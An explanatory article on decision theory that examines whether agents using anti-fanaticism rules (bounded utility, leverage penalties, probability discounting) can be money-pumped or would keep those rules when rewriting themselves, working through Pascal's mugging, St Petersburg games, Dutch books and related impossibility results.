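# Exploitability and reflective stability of agents that use anti-fanaticism rules

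## What are anti-fanaticism rules, and what would count as exploiting or abandoning one?

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm or a computer program) should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. The standard advice is to maximize expected utility: the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an option (a number for how good the agent considers it) by its probability, adds up the products, and chooses the option with the largest sum. This advice becomes strange when an outcome is extremely unlikely and extremely valuable, because a large enough utility can make up for any probability above zero, however small. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed rules to stop such outcomes from determining an agent's choices. Two questions arise about an agent that follows one of these rules: whether someone could lead it into a sure loss, and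 whether it would keep the rule if it could rewrite itself.

### Why an expected-utility maximizer pays the mugger

In a Pascal's mugging, someone demands a small payment and promises something of enormous value in return, but the promise is hard to believe. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the case in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun.

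The mugger's early offers fail. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would come back tomorrow with ten times the contents of the wallet. When the mugger raises the promise to 2,000 times, Pascal lowers his probability, since he doubts the man has that much money. So the mugger changes currency. He claims magical powers that let him grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal values happy days in strict proportion to their number, with no upper limit, and he puts the chance that the mugger has the powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, which the mugger calls 1 Util. The rest is arithmetic:

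- Break-even promise: 1 ÷ 10⁻¹⁶ = 10¹⁶ happy days.
- Final offer: 10¹⁸ happy days.
- Expected gain from paying: 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 Utils.

Pascal hands over the wallet. If paying costs *c* and the agent gives the promise a probability *p*, any promise worth more than *c*/*p* is enough to make it pay. More scepticism does not help by itself, because the mugger can always promise more. It would help if the probability fell at least as fast as the promise grew, which is how Pascal protected himself when the offer was in livres.

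Ordinary scientific caution doesn't always make the mugger's promise improbable enough to cancel its value, because value can grow much faster than complexity. Many formal accounts of reasoning put a complexity penalty on the prior, the probability an agent gives a hypothesis before it sees any evidence. Each extra bit in the shortest description of a hypothesis halves that probability. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, applies this penalty to promises of different sizes. Suppose the mugger promises to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives. A full description of his world might well run to more than 332 bits, and 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the penalty roughly cancels the promise. Now suppose he promises 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ lives. To cancel that, the description would have to be about 10¹⁰⁰ bits long, and it plainly isn't, since the number fits in half a line. Yudkowsky therefore considers Bostrom's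 figures too small to show the real difficulty, since he would readily give a stranger with such a story less than 1 chance in 10¹⁸.

Yudkowsky's original worry was about machines. A person would dismiss the mugger, but he pointed out that a program computing expected utilities from a complexity-based prior would act on whatever number it produced.

### Fanaticism, and three rules against it

Fanaticism, as philosophers use the term, is the view that for any probability *p* above zero and any finite utility *u*, there is some utility *U* so large that a chance *p* of *U*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *u* for certain (Petra Kosonen, *Expected Value Fanaticism*, 2025). Anyone who maximizes expected utility and puts no upper limit on utility must accept this, since the gamble has the higher expected utility whenever *U* is above *u*/*p*. In one of Kosonen's examples, the maximizer lets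 one person die whom it could certainly have saved, in exchange for a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people, which saves ten lives in expectation.

Fanaticism has serious arguments behind it. Kosonen retells a case in which the devil visits someone with a year to live and offers ten happy years with probability 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. He then offers a hundred years at 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by only a tenth of a percent. But after 50,000 trades, the chance of surviving is below 1 in 10²¹. To avoid that result, one has to turn down some trade that looks excellent, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. *In defence of fanaticism*, by Wilkinson, lists further problems with rejecting fanaticism, including that one's ranking of options may depend on remote events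 that one cannot affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. It concludes that fanaticism is the more plausible view. Opponents of fanaticism therefore have objections to answer even apart from exploitation.

An anti-fanaticism rule is any feature of an agent meant to stop tiny chances of vast payoffs from governing its choices. The three main proposals put this safeguard in different parts of the agent.

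Bounded utility puts an upper and a lower limit on the utility function. If the best possible outcome is worth *B* Utils more to Pascal than his present situation, a chance *p* of any outcome can add at most *pB* to his expected utility. If *p* is 10⁻¹⁶ and his wallet is worth 1 Util, he refuses every promise as long as *B* is below 10¹⁶. Kosonen notes that a very high upper limit still leads to choices that look fanatical.

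A leverage penalty lowers a hypothesis's prior probability in proportion to the number of other people the agent could affect if the hypothesis were true. Ten times as many lives means a tenth of the probability, so the product of the two stays the same. Yudkowsky credits the rationale to Robin Hanson. Only a handful of *N* people can be solely responsible for the fate of all *N*, so an agent picked at random has roughly a 1 in *N* chance of being one of them. As stated, the penalty fits a mugger who promises other people's lives better than Bostrom's mugger, who promises Pascal extra days of his own life.

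An agent that uses probability discounting treats probabilities below some threshold as zero when it makes decisions, but does not change its beliefs. In the simplest version Kosonen describes, the agent assumes that very improbable outcomes will not happen and then maximizes expected utility as usual. Pascal still gives the mugger a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance, but with a threshold of, say, one in a billion, he ignores that chance when deciding and considers only the loss of his wallet.

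### Money pumps and Dutch books

The usual way to attack a rule of choice is to show that someone could exploit an agent that follows it. *Money-Pump Arguments*, by Johan Gustafsson, opens with a professor in 1955 who is about to sign one of three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C because each time she gets more prestige for slightly less money, but she prefers C to A because C pays much more, so her preferences are cyclic. The dean gives her A, then charges her $20 for each of three swaps, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. She ends up with the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle. A money pump is a series of choices like this, in which an agent that follows its preferences pays for something it could have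 kept for free.

This version catches only people who don't look ahead. If the professor knows all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards from the last. Once she held B she would pay to get A, so accepting B means ending up with A minus her payments, and she likes C better than that. She therefore takes C and stops. But Gustafsson shows that a different order of offers also exploits people who look ahead. The dean begins by asking for $20 to go away and leave her with A. If she refuses, he will offer her B in exchange for A, and if she refuses that, he will offer her C. She knows she would take C over A at the last offer, so she would take B when he offered it, because she prefers B to C. Refusing to pay at the start therefore means ending up with B. As long as her preference for A over B is worth more than $20 to her, she pays, even though she could have kept A for free by refusing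 all three offers.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone gives a 60 percent chance to rain and also a 60 percent chance to no rain. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it stays dry. He spends $1.20 and collects $1 whether or not it rains. Dutch books usually exploit an agent's probabilities, while money pumps exploit its preferences. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz treats both as instances of one kind of argument, in which the agent acts to her "guaranteed disadvantage" against a bookie who knows no more than she does.

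### Which losses count

The last condition matters because losing to someone with inside information need not be a sign of any defect. For Gustafsson, an agent is exploitable if it knows the whole set-up in advance and could end up with something, but instead follows a plan that is certain to leave it with a version of that thing that is worse in some respect it cares about. Whether the outcome is worse depends on the agent's own ranking, not on the exploiter's profit or an onlooker's opinion of the deal.

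By this standard, the mugger has not money-pumped Pascal. Pascal will almost certainly get nothing for his 10 livres, but he could get his 10¹⁸ happy days, and by his own reckoning the gamble was worth 99 Utils more than he paid. Even if a series of muggers left him destitute, he would have preferred what he bought to what he paid each time. Anyone who thinks him foolish is objecting to his utilities or his probabilities, and would need a different sort of argument to support that objection. Likewise, an agent whose rule makes it turn down good long shots may end up poorer than other agents without ever having paid for something it could have kept for free.

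Gustafsson describes a borderline case in which someone will pay a fixed sum for any chance, however small, of a better prize. An exploiter can collect the sum while giving up almost nothing, so the case can come arbitrarily close to pure exploitation without reaching it. Gustafsson proposes a separate principle against this but grants that it may be less compelling than the principle against sure losses. A mugging is similar, except that the prize has to grow as the chance shrinks. Calling the mugging itself exploitation would require this extra principle or something like it.

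Missing out on a sure gain is also not enough to count as being exploited. Suppose a stranger offers you a little more money at each step of an endless series. You can stop at any step and keep the money, but if you never stop, the stranger takes it all back and charges you a fee. Wherever you stop, you could have had more. Even an agent with flawless preferences forgoes a sure benefit in this case, so Gustafsson limits the charge of irrationality to agents that pay for what they could have kept. A maximizer with no anti-fanaticism rule is also open to this charge, since Kosonen describes a money pump against fanatical agents that uses the St Petersburg game, a gamble with infinite expected value.

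### Plans that come apart

Many money pumps exploit agents that violate Independence. This axiom requires an agent who prefers one prospect to another to keep that preference when both are mixed with the same third prospect at the same odds. In Gustafsson's example, someone prefers $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because now she risks getting nothing either way. This violates Independence because the second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both options.

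A die roll illustrates how his pump for such preferences works. She owns a ticket that gives her a coin flip for $3 million if the die lands on 1 to 4 and nothing if it lands on 5 or 6, so she has a one-in-three chance of $3 million. Before the throw, an exploiter offers to leave her alone if she pays him $1,000. If she refuses and the die lands on 1 to 4, he will offer her a sure $1 million in place of the coin flip. Before the throw she wants to keep the coin flip, but after a lucky throw she will want the million. Her preferences therefore lack dynamic consistency. Dynamic consistency means still preferring, at each later choice, the plan one preferred at the start.

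What she does depends on how she plans. A naive agent picks whichever plan looks best at the moment without asking whether it will carry the plan out. If she is naive, she keeps her ticket, intending to flip the coin, but then takes the million. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them. If she is sophisticated, she sees that keeping the ticket amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than her present ticket minus $1,000, so she pays the fee. She has then paid for what she could have kept by declining both offers. A resolute agent carries out its original plan even where its later preferences would depart from it. If she is resolute, she refuses the fee, refuses the million, flips the coin and loses nothing to the exploiter.

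### Keeping a rule or dropping it

An agent that can change its own code or build another agent to carry on its work also faces choices about which features its successor should have. "Successor" here covers both the modified agent and the newly built one. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls a feature reflectively consistent if the agent would approve of it in a successor, and reflectively stable if the agent would insist on it in any successor.

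His example is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility is good enough. Suppose the threshold is 10. The satisficer approves of building another satisficer, with an expected utility of 12, and also of building a maximizer, with an expected utility of 40, because both exceed 10. Satisficing is therefore reflectively consistent, because the agent accepts successors that satisfice, but not reflectively stable, because it also accepts successors that don't. By contrast, an agent that values only paperclips, and tries to have as many as possible, builds only successors that do the same, so its utility function is reflectively stable. Stability means that a feature would last, whether or not the feature is good.

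This difference could determine whether an anti-fanaticism rule lasts. If the rule is merely consistent, a designer might install it and see the agent approve of it, then find that the next version of the agent lacks it.

Exploitation gives an agent one reason to drop a rule. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a Pascal who discusses the encounter with a friend and considers how to plan against future muggings. The sophisticated ticket-holder could more drastically edit her preferences, so that she would still want the coin flip after a lucky throw. If the edit cost less than $1,000, she would now prefer it to paying the exploiter's fee. Gustafsson counts such a repair against the old preferences, since an agent that has to adopt new preferences to escape a money pump has hardly defended its old ones.

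An agent's incentive to change its preferences depends partly on how likely it is to face a money pump, which Gustafsson's arguments deliberately leave out. For him, a possible pump is enough to show that a set of preferences is irrational, however unlikely the agent is to face it. An agent deciding whether to rewrite itself has to weigh that likelihood against what it would lose, by its current preferences, from choosing differently in all other situations. It could therefore be exploitable in principle and still have good reason to stay as it is.

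## How can an expected-value maximizer with no such rule be exploited?

An expected-value maximizer is an expected-utility maximizer whose utility rises without limit in proportion to the amount of some good, such as money or happy lives. Pascal was one when he handed over his wallet. Other schemes lead agents like him into a sure loss, though the mugger's did not. So showing that an agent with an anti-fanaticism rule can lose money for nothing isn't enough to reject the rule, because an agent without one can too, at least in theory.

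### A game that is better than any of its results

In the St Petersburg game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player gets $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, doubling each time. Each possible result adds $1 to the game's expected value, since ½ × $2, ¼ × $4 and ⅛ × $8 all equal $1. The number of possible results is unlimited, so the expected value is infinite. Yet the player always wins a finite sum, and half the time it is only $2.

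Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe a maximizer named Lin. She values every extra dollar equally and ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by their expected value. She also prefers one option to another whenever it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better. Suppose the game stopped after *n* flips and paid nothing if heads hadn't come up by then. This shortened game is worth exactly *n* dollars to her. The full game always pays at least as much and might pay more, so for every *n* she values it at more than *n* dollars. Lin therefore values a ticket for the game above any sum it could pay, and even if she won a billion dollars, she would prefer a new ticket to her winnings.

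Saying that the ticket has infinite value doesn't help. Suppose something, such as true love, is worth more to Lin than any amount of money. The game always pays some amount of money, so she would rather keep true love than swap it for a ticket. Anything she could have for certain is therefore worth either more or less than the ticket. Russell and Isaacs point out that this holds whatever exotic infinite numbers one uses to measure utility.

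### Paying to keep a ticket

Russell and Isaacs use this feature of the game to build a money pump, and Kosonen gives a slightly simpler version of it. It needs a second game, St Petersburg+, which has the same odds as the first but pays one unit more at every result: $3, $5, $9 and so on. (Kosonen counts the prizes in happy lives, but dollars are easier to compare with the fees.)

Lin holds a ticket for St Petersburg+, and an exploiter tells her his full plan. He will first ask for $50 to go away. If she refuses, he will wait until she learns what her ticket pays. Then he will offer her a new ticket for the ordinary St Petersburg game in exchange for her winnings and $100.

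Lin reasons backwards. Her ticket will pay a finite sum, and she will prefer the fresh game to that sum even after the $100 fee. If she refuses to pay now, she will therefore end up with St Petersburg minus $100. If she pays, she will end up with St Petersburg+ minus $50, which has the same odds and pays $51 more at every result, so she chooses to pay. But she could have kept St Petersburg+ without paying anything by declining both offers. She knew the whole set-up in advance and is certain to be $50 worse off than she could have been, so this is a money pump in the strict sense.

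The particular fees hardly matter. Lin would swap even if the later fee were a million dollars, so the exploiter could ask for half a million at the start. He doesn't have to run a game either, because she pays him before one would begin. She would still swap if she doubted that his ticket was genuine, because even a one-in-a-million chance of playing the St Petersburg game has infinite expected value.

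Lin can also lose money if she doesn't look ahead. In Russell and Isaacs's main story, she holds an ordinary ticket, A, and a stranger offers her another ordinary ticket, B, plus $100 in exchange for it. The ride to his house costs $50, and she takes it. When she arrives, she learns that B pays $16. A is still undecided, so it is worth more to her than $116, and she goes home without trading, having lost the $50. She would have done the same whatever B had paid. A resolute agent would avoid both losses, but Russell and Isaacs regard that as giving up on decision theory for every choice except the first.

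### The principles behind the pump

Kosonen connects the pump to a theorem about two principles, both of which look hard to deny.

- **Stochastic Dominance:** If prospect A is at least as likely as prospect B to yield an outcome at least as good as *x*, for every possible outcome *x*, then A is at least as good as B. If A is also more likely than B to do so for some *x*, then A is better.
- **Negative Reflection:** If A is not better than B given any possible answer to some question, then A is not better than B.

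Kosonen illustrates Negative Reflection with an umbrella that protects against both rain and sun. If you would be glad to have the umbrella in the rain and neutral about it in the sun, it would be odd to prefer leaving it at home just because you don't know the weather yet.

The two principles together imply that fanaticism is false. By Stochastic Dominance, St Petersburg+ is better than St Petersburg, since it pays more at the same odds. But if fanaticism is true, an unplayed St Petersburg game is better than any finite sum, so it is better than whatever St Petersburg+ turns out to pay. By Negative Reflection, St Petersburg+ therefore cannot be better than St Petersburg before its payout is known. This contradicts the first step, so a fanatic has to give up one of the principles.

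Lin gives up Negative Reflection, and the exploiter profits from the difference between what she prefers now and what she will prefer once she knows her result. A maximizer could instead give up Stochastic Dominance and treat both games as equally good because both have infinite expected value. It would then not have to pay the $50, but it would be indifferent to paying, since St Petersburg+ minus $50 also has infinite expected value. An exploiter might therefore still get it to give up $50 for nothing.

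The theorem also weakens one of the arguments for fanaticism. Kosonen describes a proof of fanaticism from Stochastic Dominance, Negative Reflection and a third principle, that known outcomes in faraway places shouldn't affect how one ranks options here. Since the first two imply that fanaticism is false, the three cannot all be true.

Kosonen leaves open whether principles suited to ordinary choices must also hold for games with infinitely many outcomes. Russell and Isaacs think it is hard to justify exempting such games. Lin breaks what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which roughly requires her to prefer one option to another if she would prefer it whatever she learned, even when there are infinitely many things she might learn. The version for finitely many possibilities is a standard part of decision theory. Two of the main arguments for it are that people who break it can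 end up with a plan that is sure to be worse than another available plan, and that they will sometimes pay to avoid free information, as Lin does when she pays the exploiter to leave before she learns her result. Both arguments apply just as well when a question has infinitely many possible answers. Russell and Isaacs add that such questions are ordinary, since nobody has a finite list of everything they might see when they look out of the window.

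### McGee's infinite set of bets

The philosopher Vann McGee devised a Dutch book against any agent with unbounded utility. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) retells it with a coin tossed until it lands tails. A gambler who values money linearly may take any of an infinite list of bets. The table shows what each of the first five pays, depending on when tails comes up. A blank means the bet is void.

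| | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Bet 1 | +$3 | | | |
| Bet 2 | −$4 | +$9 | | |
| Bet 3 | | −$10 | +$21 | |
| Bet 4 | | | −$22 | +$45 |
| Bet 5 | | | | −$46 |
| All bets together | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

Bet 1 also costs the gambler $1 if tails never comes up, which has probability zero. From Bet 2 on, he is twice as likely to lose as to win, but he would win slightly more than twice what he would lose. Bet 3, for example, has an expected value of 21/8 − 10/4 dollars, or 12.5 cents. Every bet is favourable, and their expected values add up to $2. But if he takes them all, he loses $1 whatever the coin does, because the gain on each bet is a dollar less than the loss on the next.

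The loss is certain only if the list of bets is infinite. Suppose he takes just the first ten. He loses $1 if tails first comes up on any of the first nine tosses, but wins $3,069 if it first comes up on the tenth. Together the ten bets have an expected value of almost $2, so a linear gambler should want them. Adding the eleventh bet turns the $3,069 win into a $1 loss, but he now wins $6,141 if tails first comes up on the eleventh toss, which is half as likely. With any finite number of bets, he still wins if tails first comes up on the last toss they cover, but an infinite list has no last toss. The prizes also have to keep roughly doubling in utility, so an agent with bounded utility would turn down some bet on the list.

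McGee knew that nobody can take infinitely many bets. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an essay in defence of bounded utility, quotes his answer that it would be surprising if people were rational only because they make finitely many choices. The essay calls this answer "more poetic than satisfying".

### When the prior already contains the game

The problems so far arise when someone offers the agent an endless game or an endless list of bets. An agent whose prior has a complexity penalty may run into trouble without such an offer. Its expected utility for an option is a sum over all the hypotheses it considers, and the sum settles on a finite value only if the terms shrink fast enough as the hypotheses' descriptions get longer. Under a complexity penalty they don't, because the value at stake can outgrow the penalty, as it did with the mugger's larger promise. As the agent considers more hypotheses,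 the running total can therefore make larger and larger jumps, up for hypotheses involving vast goods and down for those involving vast harms, so it may not approach any value, finite or infinite.

A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, makes this more concrete with a short program. The program picks a level of utility at random, with odds like those of the St Petersburg game, and then searches through possible outcomes until it finds one at least that good. Because the program is short, the prior gives it a fair probability, and running it amounts to playing the St Petersburg game. This works for any unbounded utility function that a computer can calculate. The commenter believes the result is equivalent to one Peter de Blanc published in 2007.

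Yudkowsky had worried that a machine would act on whatever number a mugger named. If the expected-utility sums don't converge, the machine has a problem even without a mugger. Christiano argues that a realistic agent that takes unbounded utility seriously should assign some probability to a St Petersburg game whichever option it chooses. Every option then has infinite expected utility, so the agent can't choose by comparing expected utilities. This failure isn't a sure loss, but it makes it harder to dismiss the St Petersburg game on the ground that no casino could offer it.

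Unbounded utility doesn't lead to this breakdown if the probabilities fall fast enough. In an example from a comment on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, each planet in the universe is worth one unit of utility, and the chance that there are exactly *n* planets is 1 in 2ⁿ. Utility has no upper limit, but its expected value is 2. An agent with this prior could not believe that it held a St Petersburg ticket with planets as prizes, because it would give the large prizes too little probability. One objection in the same discussion is that such a prior would have to treat large numbers as improbable merely because they are large. A complexity penalty doesn't do that, though a leverage penalty is meant to do something similar.

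### A contradiction without an exploiter

Christiano's own results don't require an exploiter, a series of choices, or an agent with a utility function. The simpler one shows that three conditions on an agent's preferences cannot all hold.

- **Antisymmetry:** The agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- **Unbounded Utilities:** There is an endless list of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. That is, the agent would give up any of them for a coin flip between the next one and some fixed baseline.
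- **Dominance:** If every part of a lottery is replaced with something the agent prefers, the agent prefers the new lottery.

The conflict appears in a lottery that gives a baseline worth 0 with probability 1/2, a prize worth 1 with probability 1/4, a prize worth 3 with probability 1/8, and so on, with each further prize worth three times the last and half as likely. Suppose we replace each outcome with a coin flip between 0 and the next prize up, so that 0 becomes a coin flip between 0 and 1, 1 becomes a coin flip between 0 and 3, and so on. Each coin flip has a higher expected value than the outcome it replaces, so by Dominance the new lottery is better than the old one. But the probabilities haven't changed. The chance of getting 1 is half of 1/2, which is 1/4, the chance of getting 3 is half of 1/4, which is 1/8, and so on for the larger prizes. The chance of getting 0 is 1/4 + 1/8 +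 1/16 and so on, which adds up to 1/2. The agent therefore prefers the new lottery to the old one even though they are the same lottery.

If outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, a weaker form of Dominance is enough for a contradiction. It requires only that a mixture of lotteries that are each better than a given outcome is also better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. For example, a lottery could yield +1 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/4, +9 with probability 1/8, −27 with probability 1/16, and so on. If we pair the +1 with the −3, the +9 with the −27, and so on, every pair has a negative expected value, so the lottery is worse than nothing. If we instead leave the +1 on its own and pair the −3 with the +9, and so on, every part has a positive expected value, so the lottery is better than nothing.

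Lin can't escape exploitation by being more careful about which offers she accepts, because her preferences themselves conflict. Christiano considers giving up Unbounded Utilities the easiest way out, but grants that Unbounded Utilities describes what the agent wants, and an agent can't simply decide to want something else. Christiano at first recommended that someone committed to unbounded utility stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty, but later became more sympathetic to giving up Dominance.

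Several commenters object that the proofs assume preferences over every possible lottery, including those with infinitely many outcomes, which an agent could refuse to rank. Christiano accepts this as a possible response, but replies that his own uncertainty about the future already looks like a St Petersburg lottery in the number of happy people it might contain. So whether an agent can refuse depends on its prior. If the prior falls as fast as the one in the planet example, the agent never has to rank such a lottery, but under a complexity penalty it faces one in every choice.

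### Do infinite sets of bets prove anything?

Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Dutch books have no force when they need infinitely many bets. They compare McGee's gambler to Eve, for whom Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. She may take any of the pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay, and then to have as much apple as possible. Whatever else she takes, she does better to take piece 1 as well, because adding a single piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, but if she takes them all, she must leave the Garden.

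A Dutch book is evidence of irrationality only if approving of each bet commits the gambler to approving of the whole set. Eve's case suggests that this commitment doesn't hold when the set is infinite. The gambler should compare complete sets of bets instead. Taking finitely many bets is better than taking none, which is better than taking them all. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* makes a similar point about the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 + …. Its terms can be grouped to give an endless sum of +1s or an endless sum of −1s, but nobody concludes from this that there must be a largest number.

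Arntzenius and colleagues also doubt that unbounded utility is to blame. Suppose the bookie splits each bet on the list into many small ones, each with a different person who risks $1 to win more than $2. Each bet is good for the person who takes it, even if their utility is bounded, but together these people are certain to lose money.

If the offers come one at a time, the agent also has to predict its own later choices. *Money-Pump Arguments* claims that agents who conform to expected utility theory avoid exploitation even in an infinite series of trades, if they use foresight. Arntzenius and colleagues agree that foresight can help. If Eve expects that taking the first piece would lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse. But if she is sure that her present choice has no influence on her later ones, they conclude that she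 is rationally required to take every piece, even though she can see what will happen. They think only an ability to bind herself would save her. The two positions appear to conflict on this case.

Neither reply protects Lin, since her pump has only two offers and she pays because she looks ahead. Gustafsson's defence of expected utility theory in *Money-Pump Arguments* is limited to prospects with finitely many outcomes, so it doesn't cover her ticket. He would extend the theory to infinitely many outcomes by adding an axiom that Lin's preferences violate. The replies don't affect Christiano's results either. Those results involve no sequence of choices to foresee, and a lottery yields only one of its prizes, whereas McGee's gambler takes on all his bets together. An agent that denied that a set of individually good bets must be good would still face the contradiction unless it also gave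 up Dominance.

Arntzenius and colleagues have an argument that would excuse Lin. They describe two lottery tickets whose values are related so that, whichever value you learn, the other ticket has the higher expected value. If you learn that one ticket is worth $8, for example, the other has a 3/7 chance of being worth $16 and a 4/7 chance of being worth $4, so its expected value is about $9.14. An official tells you the value of the first ticket and offers, for one cent, to pay you the value of the second minus the value of the first. (If the difference is negative, you pay him.) He then erases your memory of the first value, tells you the second, and offers the reverse deal for another cent. You accept both times and lose two cents for certain. Arntzenius and colleagues find no fault with either choice. They think that you lose because you cannot control your future self, and that this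 is not a failure of rationality.

Russell and Isaacs reply that this excuse does not depend on infinity. It would equally excuse the ticket-holder who violated Independence and paid $1,000 to keep her coin flip. Someone who accepts the excuse for Lin can no longer use money pumps of that kind to defend the standard axioms, or to criticize an agent for following an anti-fanaticism rule.

### What a finite promise can do

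All the sure losses above need infinitely many possible outcomes. Lin's pump, for instance, fails if both games stop after 1,000 flips. The fresh game is then worth $1,000, or $900 after the exploiter's fee. Lin would swap if her ticket paid $513 or less, which happens 511 times in 512, but keep any larger win. The option to swap is worth about $890 to her, so she has no reason to pay $50 to prevent it.

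Bostrom's mugger can exploit an expected-value maximizer with only finite promises, and so can the devil who offers ever longer lives at slightly worse odds. The agent could stop after ten trades with the devil, with a 99 percent chance of ten billion happy years, but it keeps trading until it is almost certain to die at once. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* calls an agent that pays such muggers very exploitable because anyone can get money out of it, though neither the mugging nor the devil's series of trades is strictly a money pump.

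In practice the mugger is the greater danger, because he only has to name a large enough number, whereas Lin's exploiter needs her to believe in a game with no upper limit on its prizes. A rule could make an agent refuse every mugger it is likely to meet and still leave it open to Lin's pump. To prevent the pump too, the rule would have to ensure that the agent never values a gamble more than every prize it could pay.

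## Can an agent with bounded utility be money-pumped?

An agent that maximizes the expectation of a bounded utility function never values a gamble above every prize it could pay, so Lin's pump doesn't work on it. The standard pumps don't work either, provided the agent applies one utility function to total outcomes, which include everything it values and not just the results of its latest choice. But its choices then depend on things it cannot affect, such as how many people live on distant planets. An agent could avoid this dependence by applying the bound to each choice separately, but then two offers are enough to make it pick a combination that pays less, at the same odds, than one it turned down.

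### Why the standard pumps fail

Let *x* be the total number of good lives, and let the agent's utility be *x*/(*K* + *x*), where *K* is 10¹⁰ lives. Utility is 0 if there are no good lives and ½ if there are 10¹⁰. As the number grows, utility approaches 1 but never reaches it.

The expected utility of a mixture of prospects is the average of their expected utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent prefers A to B, mixing each with C at the same odds adds the same amount to both averages, so the agent still prefers the mixture that contains A, as Independence requires. Russell and Isaacs call the extension of this principle to mixtures of infinitely many prospects Countable Independence. The agent satisfies it too, because each prospect has an expected utility between 0 and 1, so the average is also between 0 and 1, and replacing any part of the mixture with something the agent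 prefers raises it. With an unbounded utility function, this isn't guaranteed, since the sum may be infinite.

Suppose Lin's exploiter offers this agent St Petersburg tickets whose prizes are lives. As long as there are far fewer than 10¹⁰ other lives, a ticket is worth about as much to the agent as 33 lives for certain. The agent would never give up its winnings and another 100 lives for a fresh ticket, so it has no reason to give up 50 lives beforehand to prevent the swap.

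The agent is also dynamically consistent if it updates its probabilities in the standard way, so it keeps to its plans without having to be resolute. A plan's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the expected utilities of continuing it from each situation it might lead to. If a different continuation were better in one of those situations, a plan containing it would have been better from the start. When the agent can keep something for free by declining every offer, it prefers that plan to any plan that leaves it with the same thing minus a fee, and it still prefers to decline at every step. An endless series of offers, such as the pieces of Eve's apple, can still leave it worse off, because Eve's problem doesn't depend on unbounded utility.

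### Does rationality require a bound?

Some of the best-known axioms of decision theory rule out unbounded utility. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage started from an agent's preferences among acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to possible states of the world. He showed that an agent whose preferences obey his axioms behaves as if it had probabilities and utilities. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded, though Savage had not assumed this. Kosonen notes that standard axiom systems for expected utility typically require bounded utilities.

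The relevant axiom is Savage's seventh, which says that if no possible outcome of an act is better than some alternative, then the act is no better than that alternative. Lin violates it when she ranks St Petersburg+ above a fresh ticket for the ordinary game, since she prefers that ticket to every prize St Petersburg+ could pay. Fishburn's proof relies on a similar conflict, because if utility is unbounded, one can always construct two acts that lead to a contradiction.

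A defender of unbounded utility can give up the seventh axiom. The other six are enough for acts with finitely many outcomes, and someone who can offer only such acts could not exploit the agent for dropping the seventh. *Utility need not be bounded*, an essay against the argument from Savage, revises the axioms to allow unbounded utility. The revised system admits the St Petersburg game as a second-class act and excludes wilder games, such as one whose prizes alternate between gains and losses. Savage's axioms therefore don't prove that utility must be bounded, but anyone who rejects the bound has to treat infinite gambles as exceptions, which Russell and Isaacs consider hard to justify.

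Weakening Continuity instead doesn't help. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and another is worse. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, drops Continuity but keeps the countable form of Independence. The resulting agent ranks prospects by lists of numbers, comparing the first numbers and moving on to the next only to break ties. Every number on the list is still bounded, but the agent can be fanatical in a new way. If it put lives first and money second, for example, it would give up any amount of money for the slightest chance of a gain in lives.

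### The probability threshold inside a bound

If an agent's utility is bounded, there is a probability below which it won't give up a given sure gain for a chance at any prize, however large. Suppose *W* good lives already exist, and the agent can either add one more for certain or take a chance *p* of adding an unlimited number. Its utility now is *W*/(*K* + *W*), so even an unlimited number of lives could add only *K*/(*K* + *W*). One more life adds *K*/((*K* + *W*)(*K* + *W* + 1)). The gamble is better only when *p* exceeds the ratio of the second gain to the first, which is 1/(*K* + *W* + 1), or about 1/(*K* + *W*).

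| Lives already present | Most utility the agent could gain | Utility of one more life | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 0 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| *W* = 9*K* | 0.1 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹¹ |

Above the threshold, some finite promise is enough. At twice the threshold, a promise of *K* + *W* lives will do.

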